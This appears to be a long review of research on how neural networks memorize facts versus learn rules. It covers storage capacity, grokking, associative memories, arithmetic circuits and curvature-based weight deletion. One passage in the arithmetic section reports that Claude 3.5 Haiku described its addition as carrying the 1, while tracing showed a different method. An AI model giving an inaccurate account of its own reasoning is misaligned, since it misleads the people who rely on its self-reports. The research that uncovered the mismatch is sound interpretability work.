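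Most of the information must be in the embedding table. It has 16,643 rows, one for each entity and relation, with 19 numbers in each, or 316,217 parameters. Adding the other 4,617 gives about 321,000 parameters, or 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues give the same count for their other datasets:

| Facts | Width | Share of parameters in embedding table | Bits per parameter outside table | Bits per parameter overall |
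|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

Linear storage also predicts that the width of the embedding table grows with the logarithm of the number of entities, n. Each new entity adds three facts, which take 3 log2 n bits to specify, and one row to the table. If the table stores 2.2 bits per parameter and holds nearly all the facts, each row needs about 3 log2(n)/2.2 numbers, or 19 for 16,640 entities. The number of rows already grows in proportion to the number of facts, so the width has to grow only because each object takes more bits to specify when there are more objects to choose from.

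If the formula held for 15 billion facts, the size of Wikidata, it would give a width of about 55, with fewer than 40,000 parameters outside the table. The table would have 5 billion rows and 275 billion parameters.

Another of their experiments tests this explanation by keeping the number of facts at 9,216 but using fewer entities and more relations, which shrinks the table. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the network needed a width of 45, and its parameters outside the table rose from about 500 to 25,000. Counting all parameters, the first network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8. When there was less room in the table, the rest of the network had to store the facts instead.

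Adding layers has a similar effect. At a width of 8, going from one layer to 16 raised the number of facts the network could learn from 730 to 4,850, or about 6.6 times as many. But the embedding table also had to grow with the number of entities, and when all parameters are counted, the network again held between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth tested.

The exact number of bits stored per parameter may depend on the network's design. OLMo-3, a newer transformer, learned 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of about 14 to learn as many. OLMo-3's result is about 2.7 bits per parameter if the model has separate input and output embedding tables, as OLMo models usually do, or 5.3 if it has a single shared table.

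In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved that a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of subjects is enough if the embeddings encode the facts. They also pointed out that the total number of parameters remains similar. Most language models have a fixed vocabulary and build names out of several tokens, so their embedding tables don't grow with the number of people.

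### When the facts have structure

Basareh and colleagues also tried datasets in which some facts follow from others. In one, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so each fact implied its reverse and there were about half as many bits to store. In another, the third relation combined the first two, as "is the grandmother of" combines "is the mother of" and "is a parent of", so a third of the facts followed from the rest.

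With 360 or more facts, both kinds of structured data fit in a narrower network than the same number of random facts. This differs from Lu and colleagues' finding that reversed and derived facts took up as much room as unrelated ones. Training may explain the difference. Basareh and colleagues saw the advantage of structure only when they tuned weight decay and the way the learning rate changed over time, as well as the learning rate and batch size. They added these two settings at the same time, so it isn't clear which of them mattered.

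With the limited tuning, the width needed for random facts also grew much faster, roughly as N^0.75. Poor training can therefore make a network's capacity look smaller and hide its ability to use a rule. Results changed little when some facts were made more common than others, following Zipf's law, but even the rarest fact appeared in every pass and was seen up to 40,000 times.

The narrower networks are evidence that training found a shorter description of the structured data. They don't show that a network would apply the rule to new cases, because the researchers tested only facts from the training data. A direct test would omit the reverses of some symmetric facts from training and check whether the network could supply them.

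## Experiments on grokking, the late switch from memorizing to generalizing

A table of sums with some answers missing is a simple test of whether a network has learned a rule. Here is the table for addition modulo 5, where answers start again from 0 after 4, with 14 of the 25 answers filled in:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | ? | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
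| **2** | 2 | 3 | ? | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | ? | 3 |

A network that stores these 14 answers separately has no basis for predicting the other 11, while one that has learned the rule gets them all right. The task is harder than it looks because the network receives each number as an unrelated symbol and has to learn even that 3 comes after 2.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables like this with numbers from 0 to 96. The operations included addition, subtraction and division. Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Without zero, the division table is the subtraction table modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those answers right within 1,000 updates. It showed very little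 sign of generalizing for the first 100,000 updates, and needed close to a million to get nearly all the missing answers right.

They named this grokking, meaning generalization that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. It is puzzling because the network had room to keep the memorized answers indefinitely. Half of the table contains about 31,000 bits, and the network had about 400,000 parameters.

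The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For an operation that combines rearrangements of five objects, the training data had to cover at least about a quarter of the table. Near that limit, removing 1 percent of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With much more data, networks learned the training answers and the missing ones at about the same time.

### Addition by rotation

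In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and worked out what it computed once it had generalized.

The network adds modulo 113 by turning around a circle, like the hand of a clock. Suppose the hand moves 14/113 of a full turn for each unit. To add 50 and 100, it moves 150 units, which is about 18.584 turns. Moving 37 units is about 4.584 turns, so the hand ends at the same position. The right answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

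The network represents a position on the circle by its cosine and sine. It combines the positions of two numbers a and b using identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w is the angle the hand moves per unit. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), the same wave that Doshi and colleagues found in networks trained on partly corrupted tables.

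A single circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With steps of 14/113 of a turn, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five step sizes (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113) and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the same wrong answer would score 1.4 and the right one 5.

Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of these five waves from the network's output sharply increased its errors, while removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70 percent. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

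Nanda and colleagues could then track the five waves through the training run, including the period before the network's accuracy on new sums improved. For the first 1,400 passes through the data (one update each), the network memorized its training answers and made no use of the waves. From pass 1,400 to about 9,400, it relied increasingly on the waves, even for answers it had already memorized, but its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorized table, and accuracy on new sums suddenly improved. The network had therefore built the rule gradually, well before the jump in accuracy.

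### Why the network switches

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network that already gets every training answer right would change its method. Their explanation depends on weight decay, which pushes all weights toward zero. Training also lowers the loss by raising the scores of correct answers, which takes larger weights. They call a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular computation, efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. When one circuit recalls the answers and another calculates them, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the penalty on large weights by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

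Grokking occurs only if the circuit for the rule is more efficient than the circuit for memorizing, but slower to learn. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, test performance improved without a delay when both learned at the same speed, and never improved when the rule's circuit was the less efficient one.

Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store every new answer, while a circuit for addition already produces it. To confirm this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorize. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned addition did not. This resembles the comparison between a list of birthdays and a short program for addition, except that efficiency here is measured by the size of the weights rather than the number of bits.

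There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Memorizing is more efficient below that size, even though a rule exists. Varma and colleagues drew two predictions from this.

The first prediction was that a network could lose a rule it had already learned, which they called ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until the networks generalized, then continued training on only part of it. The smaller dataset contained nothing new and nothing that contradicted the rule, and the networks already answered every sum in it correctly. Yet when it was small enough, their accuracy on the other sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The drop was abrupt and occurred at the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as predicted. This differs from the common kind of forgetting, in which networks lose old material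 while training on new material.

The other prediction, semi-grokking, was that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalize only partly. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 sums. At least six ended with middling accuracy, including one at 83 percent. This is weaker support, because the theory allowed for such mixtures without requiring them. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalizing fully, so the six may have needed more training.

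### A table with no rule

A table of random answers, such as a list of strangers' birthdays, has no critical dataset size. Memorizing still becomes less efficient as the table grows, but the network can't replace it with a more efficient circuit, however long it trains.

A network can fail to find the rule behind a table, even when the rule is simple to state. Power and colleagues tried the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which is nearly as short as addition. Their networks memorized the training answers but did not generalize within the 100,000 updates allowed, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. They wrote that the data are "effectively random" to such a network. So although a late jump in accuracy on new cases is good evidence of a rule, the absence of a jump doesn't show that the data are arbitrary.

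### More data or a wider network

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured what determines how soon a network generalizes. The experiment covered 384 combinations of settings for small networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. The number of updates before accuracy on new cases passed 95 percent was roughly

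T ∝ H^−0.27 × D^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

where H is the network's width, D is the share of the table in the training data, η is the learning rate (which sets the size of each update), and λ is the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data made generalization about four times faster, and doubling the width made it only about 1.2 times faster.

The formula explains 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of T, or 82 percent with terms for how the settings interact. It describes only the 297 runs that generalized. Another 28 became unstable, and 59 did not generalize within 150,000 updates. The networks had at most 960,000 parameters, and the estimate for width comes from only three values. T also counts from the start of training, and some of the fastest runs generalized within a few hundred updates. The formula therefore describes how long a network takes to learn the rule, which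 doesn't always measure the delay between memorizing and generalizing.

Doubling the data cut the number of updates by about three quarters but total computation by only about half, because each update used the whole training set and so took roughly twice as much computation. Kataria estimates that doubling the width increased total computation about 3.3 times.

The formula probably fails near the critical dataset size. For training on 30 percent of the table, it implies that removing 1 percent of the data would lengthen training by less than 10 percent, but Power and colleagues found an increase of 40 to 50 percent for a different operation.

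In the grokking experiments, more data sped up learning more than extra width did, whereas in the capacity experiments on arbitrary facts it mostly gave a network more to store.

### Does grokking need weight decay?

In Varma and colleagues' account, weight decay makes a network stop using its memorized answers. Several other theories explain grokking by the size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed it to a mismatch between the weight sizes that give a low training loss and those that give a low test loss. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

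Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for the delay:

delay ∝ (1/γ) × log(V_mem / V_post)

V_mem and V_post are the sums of the squared weights after memorizing and after generalizing, and γ is the rate at which the weights shrink. In the simplest case, γ is the learning rate times the weight decay. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so weight decay alone shrinks the weights by 0.1 percent per update and halves them in about 690 updates. With a tenth of the weight decay, halving them takes about 6,900 updates, and with no weight decay this shrinkage does not occur. In 293 training runs, the delay varied with weight decay much as the formula predicts. Truong and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a delay can occur only if the memorizing solution has larger weights than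 the generalizing one.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) proposes how weight decay could lead a network to learn the rule. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so the network's outputs stay slightly short of their targets even after every training answer is right. The remaining error keeps changing the network's learned features until they suit the task.

Too much weight decay prevents generalization. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) tested transformers with up to 85 million parameters on modular arithmetic. With weight decay well below about 0.016, the models almost never generalized in the time allowed. Between 0.1 and 2.0, nearly all did, and the time needed fell from 1,090 passes through the data to 83 as weight decay increased. At a weight decay of 10, training collapsed.

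But Power and colleagues' best-known run used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues could not get their networks to grok without some form of regularization. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that ordinary training has an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that weight decay isn't necessary, using a model simple enough to analyze completely. Each input has one informative number, εy, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and ε is small. It also has d random numbers, z, that are unrelated to the label. The model predicts

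f = u × v × εy + w · z

where u, v and the list of weights w are all learned. In a finite training set, some of the random numbers happen to match the labels, and the model quickly learns to exploit these coincidences. This gives it high accuracy on the training data and none of the ability to label new inputs. The informative term grows much more slowly, because ε is small and because u and v both start small and each can grow only as fast as the other allows.

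In one example, with 400 training inputs, 360 random numbers in each and ε = 0.01, the informative term develops on a time scale of about 500 units, while the coincidences take a few units at most. Without weight decay, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy. Weight decay of even 0.001 shrinks the informative term to nothing, and the model never generalizes.

In Truong and colleagues' theory, the delay before generalization begins once the training loss is zero, when only weight decay still changes the weights systematically. Gning and Dohmatob instead define the delay as the time between training accuracy and test accuracy each passing a chosen target. A model can label nearly every training example correctly while its loss is still above zero, and in their example this remaining loss drives the informative term. With more random numbers than training inputs, the model could fit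 the labels perfectly by coincidence. The remaining loss would then vanish, and by their analysis the model would never generalize.

Both results can therefore be right. The loss that Power and colleagues used can get very close to zero but never reach it, so a network can keep learning slowly without weight decay.

Delayed generalization may not be a single phenomenon. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other methods without hidden layers, and could induce it by adding irrelevant inputs. Pracher and colleagues note that models with fixed features can show the same relationship between weight decay and delay as networks that learn new ones. Weight decay clearly controls how long the delay lasts in many arithmetic experiments, but a late rise in test accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause.

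### A critical amount of text

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for a critical dataset size in ordinary text by training one-layer transformers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. After the network had fitted its training reviews, its accuracy on new reviews stayed near 50 percent, the level of guessing, for about 350,000 updates, then jumped to about 87 percent.

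To get this result, they had to start with weights ten times the usual size and use weak weight decay. The threshold was much less sharp than in arithmetic. With business reviews from Yelp, cutting the training data by 90 percent lowered accuracy by only about 5 percent. Reviews contain many partly reliable clues, such as the word "terrible", and a network can learn some of them without the others. Varma and colleagues expect their sharp transition only where a network has no intermediate solution between memorizing and learning the full rule.

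Zhu and colleagues also found that larger networks needed more data to generalize, whereas in Kataria's experiments wider networks generalized slightly sooner. The difference may arise because Zhu and colleagues used unusually large starting weights, and a larger network has more of these weights to shrink. They suggest that grokking is rarely visible in large language models because large datasets and stronger regularization make memorizing and generalizing happen together.

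### Combining stored facts

A rule can also apply to arbitrary facts. Nobody can work out that Barack's wife is Michelle or that Michelle was born in 1964, but together these facts imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer could learn to make such inferences without writing out the intermediate step.

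The experiment used 2,000 invented entities, each with 20 random links to others, for a total of 40,000 basic facts. The training data contained every basic fact and many of the two-step facts that follow from them. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2 percent of the two-step questions it hadn't seen. After about 50 times as many updates, it could answer nearly all of them. Given the size of the dataset and the number of examples in each update, that is over 1,000 passes through the data.

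The network again switches to the rule because the rule requires less storage. The training data contained 7.2 two-step facts for each basic fact used to derive them, so a model that memorized everything would have to store about 312,000 facts. The mechanism that Wang and colleagues found inside the trained network looks up the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of the 38,000 basic facts, or 76,000. Generalization came sooner when the ratio of two-step facts to basic facts was higher. With a ratio of 18, the model got 96.7 percent of new questions right before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not change the number of passes through the training data needed to generalize.

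Grokking removed the need to store facts that follow from the basic ones, but the model still had to memorize each basic fact separately, however long it trained.

Wang and colleagues also held back 2,000 basic facts from all the two-step examples, so the model saw them only on their own. It learned these facts but never combined them in two-step problems, even after 2 million updates. Its upper layers had no copy of them, because nothing in training had required one. The model did succeed with such facts when it compared two entities, a task in which neither lookup depends on the other's result.

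An obscure person's details may likewise appear in a language model's training data only as isolated statements. If so, the model could have learned two related facts and still fail to combine them in a single step. Writing out the intermediate answer helps because the model can then retrieve each fact separately.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that transformers can learn to generalize without the long wait of grokking. When their training data included enough basic and combined facts, they learned the same way of reasoning as transformers that grokked and applied it to new facts equally well.

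### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so there may be no long period in which a model has fitted its data but can't yet generalize. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such a period in OLMoE, an openly released mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten versions saved during its training. They counted a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low, and measured generalization by accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, programming and other subjects.

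Researchers studying a mixture-of-experts model report that grokking happens at different times for different kinds of data. Test scores rose after the loss on related passages had leveled off, and the delay was longer for harder material. Over the same period, the model began sending similar passages through similar sequences of experts. The researchers interpret this as a shift from storing individual passages to sharing knowledge between them.

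Morris and colleagues showed that a low loss isn't good evidence of memorization, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage may become low before the model has trained on it. The tests also involve different tasks from the training text, so scores could rise later only because the tasks are harder. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that Li and colleagues trained each saved version further before testing it, which makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

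Muckatira and colleagues tried to reproduce the original comparison more closely. They trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they identified the phrase that shows the difference and checked whether it appeared word for word in the training text. In five kinds of grammatical pattern, the models reached 80 percent accuracy sooner on pairs whose phrases appeared in the training text than on the other pairs.

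Randomly divided groups of the same sizes rarely showed such a large gap, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But phrases that occur in web text probably also use more common words and constructions, which would make them easier even for a model that had memorized none of them. A phrase also counted as seen if it first appeared after the model had passed 80 percent. The gap is what one would expect if a model memorizes phrases before learning the grammar behind them, but it could also arise if the model learns the grammar of familiar words first.

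## Inside trained networks: where facts and rules are stored

The small networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on addition tables split fairly neatly into units for the rule and units for the corrupted answers. A language model stores far more, and its developers do not assign facts and rules to different parts. Researchers look for a division by reading information out of the model's internal activity, by changing that activity, or by deleting weights and checking which abilities get worse. They have found parts that matter more for recall than for reasoning, but also that arithmetic, which follows a rule, relies partly on lookups.

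### Storing facts as a sum of outer products

An associative memory stores many pairs of vectors in a single matrix of weights. In each pair, the key represents what a question is about and the value represents the answer. The outer product of a value u and a key e, written ueᵀ, is a matrix containing every number in u multiplied by every number in e. The memory W is the sum of these matrices. Multiplying it by a key e gives

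We = u₁(e₁ · e) + u₂(e₂ · e) + …

so each stored value comes back in proportion to the overlap between its own key and the key in the question. The memory's answer is the value that best matches this mixture.

Here are three people's birth months, with vectors of only two numbers:

| Person | Key | Month | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | March | (0, 1) |
| Ben | (0, 1) | July | (1, 0) |
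| Cleo | (0.6, 0.8) | October | (−1, 0) |

With only Ana and Ben stored, the rows of W are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Ana's key returns exactly March and Ben's returns exactly July, because their keys are perpendicular. Adding Cleo changes the rows to (−0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0). Ana's key still gives March. Ben's now returns (0.2, 0), which is still closest to July, but by a much smaller margin. Cleo's returns (−0.2, 0.6), which scores 0.6 for March and 0.2 for October, so the memory gives Cleo March instead of October.

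Stored facts interfere less when their vectors contain more numbers. Two random vectors of length 1, with 1,000 numbers each, typically overlap by about 0.03. An unrelated fact changes a wrong answer's score by the overlap of the keys times the overlap of the values, or about 0.001. These changes have random signs, so 10,000 facts together change the score by only about 0.1, while the right answer scores about 1. A matrix of a million weights can therefore hold 10,000 facts, although only 1,000 keys can be perpendicular to each other.

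Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that if every fact has a different answer, the number of facts such a matrix can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant words and recall the answer. Either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights can store the facts if there are enough of those weights, so the task alone doesn't determine where a transformer stores them.

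Nichani and colleagues also analyzed how a simplified version learns. It goes through what they call the hallucination stage, in which its answer depends only on the relation. Asked for the capital of France, it would give a mixture of capitals, because it has learned what kind of answer fits but not yet which answer belongs to which subject.

### Facts in the feed-forward layers

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's feed-forward blocks work as memories of this kind. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write the idea as

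output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the block's input, σ is a nonlinear function, and the sum runs over the block's neurons. A neuron's input weights kᵢ are its key and its output weights vᵢ are its value. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the output. Geva's group found that keys responded to particular topics or phrases and that the values favored suitable next words, as Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) recount in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*.

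In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed the activity inside language models and concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers were the main store of facts about a subject. In 2023, Geva and others found that attention also plays a role by carrying information about the subject to where the model uses it. These findings encouraged methods that edit a fact by changing a few selected weights. But changing a layer's activity can alter an answer even if the fact only passes through that layer and is stored in other weights.

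### Facts in the embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues studied a different arrangement, in which each subject's embedding contains the facts about that subject. In their proof, the embedding has a separate block of numbers for each relation, such as birthplace or occupation. The feed-forward layers only need to select the block for the requested relation. They do this the same way for every subject, so they don't need to store facts about any of them. With N subjects and R relations, an embedding of 6R log N + 1 numbers is enough.

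To test whether training produces this arrangement, they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Training could adjust the embeddings in some runs, while in others the input embeddings stayed frozen at their random starting values, so the network had to store the facts in its other weights. With 16 relations, the networks with trained embeddings could learn every fact at a width of 128, while those with frozen embeddings needed a width of 512.

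The gap widened as the researchers increased the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations. With trained embeddings, the embedding table supplied the storage, and each doubling of the subjects added a roughly constant amount to the necessary width. With frozen embeddings, each doubling roughly doubled the width if the feed-forward block had a fixed 64 hidden units, and raised it by about 40 percent if the hidden units increased along with the width. In both frozen cases, the number of feed-forward weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

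Further tests supported the proposed division of labor. A simple linear map could read nearly every fact from the trained embeddings but did no better than chance on the frozen ones. When the researchers changed the part of the internal activity that encoded one relation, the answer for that relation changed and the others mostly stayed the same. They then froze a trained network, generated new random facts, and calculated new subject embeddings to encode them. The network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts without further training. Its feed-forward block had learned a general rule for selecting an answer from the arbitrary facts held in the embeddings.

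When networks were too narrow, between 78 and 84 percent of their mistakes were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like giving a woman's birthplace when asked where she works. With random guessing, the share would be 0.37 percent. At the same accuracy, the share was 84 percent with trained embeddings and 39 percent with frozen ones. Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance between these errors and language models' hallucinations but have not tested the connection.

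They also proved that answering a chain of questions in a single pass can require a much wider model. If the embeddings hold the facts, a chain of k steps needs a width proportional to R^k, where R is the number of relations, because each embedding must include every answer the chain could reach. With ten relations and three steps, each embedding needs a thousand blocks instead of ten. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, it can look up that answer's own embedding, and the width hardly has to grow. Wang and colleagues' transformer avoided the same problem with its second copy of the facts.

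In released language models, where most names span several tokens, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for facts in the activity at a name's last token. They used T-REx, a benchmark that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata, limited to facts the models already knew. In three models, a linear map applied to this activity ranked the first token of the right answer highest for 53 to 55 percent of facts, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer. The map worked best about three-quarters of the way through each model. This suggests that the earlier layers gradually assemble facts about the subject, but the result is correlational and doesn't identify the weights that store them.

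### One procedure for addition, or many shortcuts

In a 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found a method between memorizing every sum and working from right to left and carrying, as children learn to do. One path through the model estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so a close enough estimate and the last digit together give 95.

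In the last-digit step, the model looks up the answer in a memorized table of one-digit sums. The table is small, but the model can use it for numbers of any size and in very different settings. The same internal feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. So a general procedure can be built partly from stored associations. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model answered that it carried the 1, but the tracing showed a different method.

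Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems with numbers up to 1,000. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the model's performance on each operation. The researchers could assign 91 percent of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic, though they had defined the types by looking at the neurons.

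Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got many answers right because several heuristics apply to each problem. When the intact model made a mistake, it usually had enough relevant heuristics, but together they boosted the right answer less than on problems it solved correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, which has publicly available versions from throughout its training, the heuristics accumulated gradually. Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, as the rule replaces memorized answers in grokking.

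Other researchers have found a more unified procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much as Nanda and colleagues' small transformer did. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found rotations in Llama-3.1-8B even when a question doesn't look like arithmetic. To work out which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a different question about months, the model tended to answer February.

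Much of this addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the feed-forward neurons in one layer. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's feed-forward block left it at 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups that track the sum on circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them shifted probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

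These accounts are closer than they sound. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to the last digit of a sum as a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues treat it as part of a rotation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes a similar point about the 28 neurons, which work in parallel and identify the answer together, although each one's computation is ambiguous by itself. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that a model may use both heuristics and exact computation. The number of cases the combined mechanism covers matters more than these differences, but the experiments mostly used numbers small enough to be single tokens.

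The mechanism seems to work across different ways of stating a problem. Naganna and colleagues found that three Llama models used many of the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying those neurons' activity from the successful attempt corrected over 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. But the copied activity came from late layers, at the position just before the model gave its answer, so the copying may simply have transferred the answer.

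Longer sums also require carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of a digit varies with the incoming carry. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could also read carries from the activity of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, but could not reliably control them. Dalton chose problems in which changing one carry should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 test pairs, one method produced the expected answer 12.5 percent of the time in the final model and 1.6 percent in an earlier version, and another method never produced it.

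The model may represent carries in a form that these methods missed, or it may not use the information that Dalton could read. Dalton points out that no earlier study had changed an output digit and correctly updated the carry while leaving the rest of the calculation intact. The known circuits may therefore be only part of how language models add long numbers.

### Deleting the weights that few examples use

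Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a separation that would apply to many tasks at once. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. The loss on a memorized passage rises very sharply in some directions, but these differ from passage to passage. The average curvature over many examples should therefore be high in directions that many examples share and low in directions that only a few use. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for one example and zero for the rest, their averages are 1 and 0.1.

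Calculating all the curvatures exactly is impractical for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It splits a weight matrix into components, each proportional to the outer product of an output direction and an input direction, as in an associative memory. A component's estimated curvature is λμ, where μ measures how strong the inputs are along the input direction and λ measures how sensitive the loss is along the output direction. For feed-forward weights in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

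Before the deletion, the model could recite 99.9 percent of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterward it could recite 3.4 percent. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
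| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The two rows on factual questions are the best evidence that stored facts and more general skills depend on different weights. The model could still find answers in a text, but it had lost some of the facts it needed to answer without one. The loss seemed greater for rarer facts. Accuracy hardly changed for common relations such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent for the chief executives of companies. The ranking of relations by frequency was approximate and came from a different model.

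Errors in arithmetic are harder to explain, because one might expect a rule that covers many cases to survive the edit. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original up to the final step, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need specialized directions that other tasks rarely use. Their experiments can't distinguish these explanations. The second is plausible because a small mechanism can serve many sums, as Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons do.

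Low average curvature means that a direction matters little for most of the text used to measure the curvature. If that text contains few calculations, the weights for addition could have curvature about as low as the weights for an obscure fact. The method therefore separates weights by how widely they are used, not by whether they store rules or arbitrary facts.

The tests also differ in how easily a damaged model can still answer correctly. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, while a model that has to choose between "true" and "false" can be right half the time by guessing. The percentages in the table aren't corrected for guessing, so they may exaggerate the gap between logic and arithmetic.

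Suppressing memorized text may not require measuring curvature. Merullo and colleagues instead deleted the components that contribute least to a weight matrix. With separately tuned settings, this reduced exact recitation to 3.0 percent and damaged ordinary text prediction about as much as the curvature method did. They suggest that the two methods may pick out similar directions. They don't claim to have erased the memories, which might return with further training.

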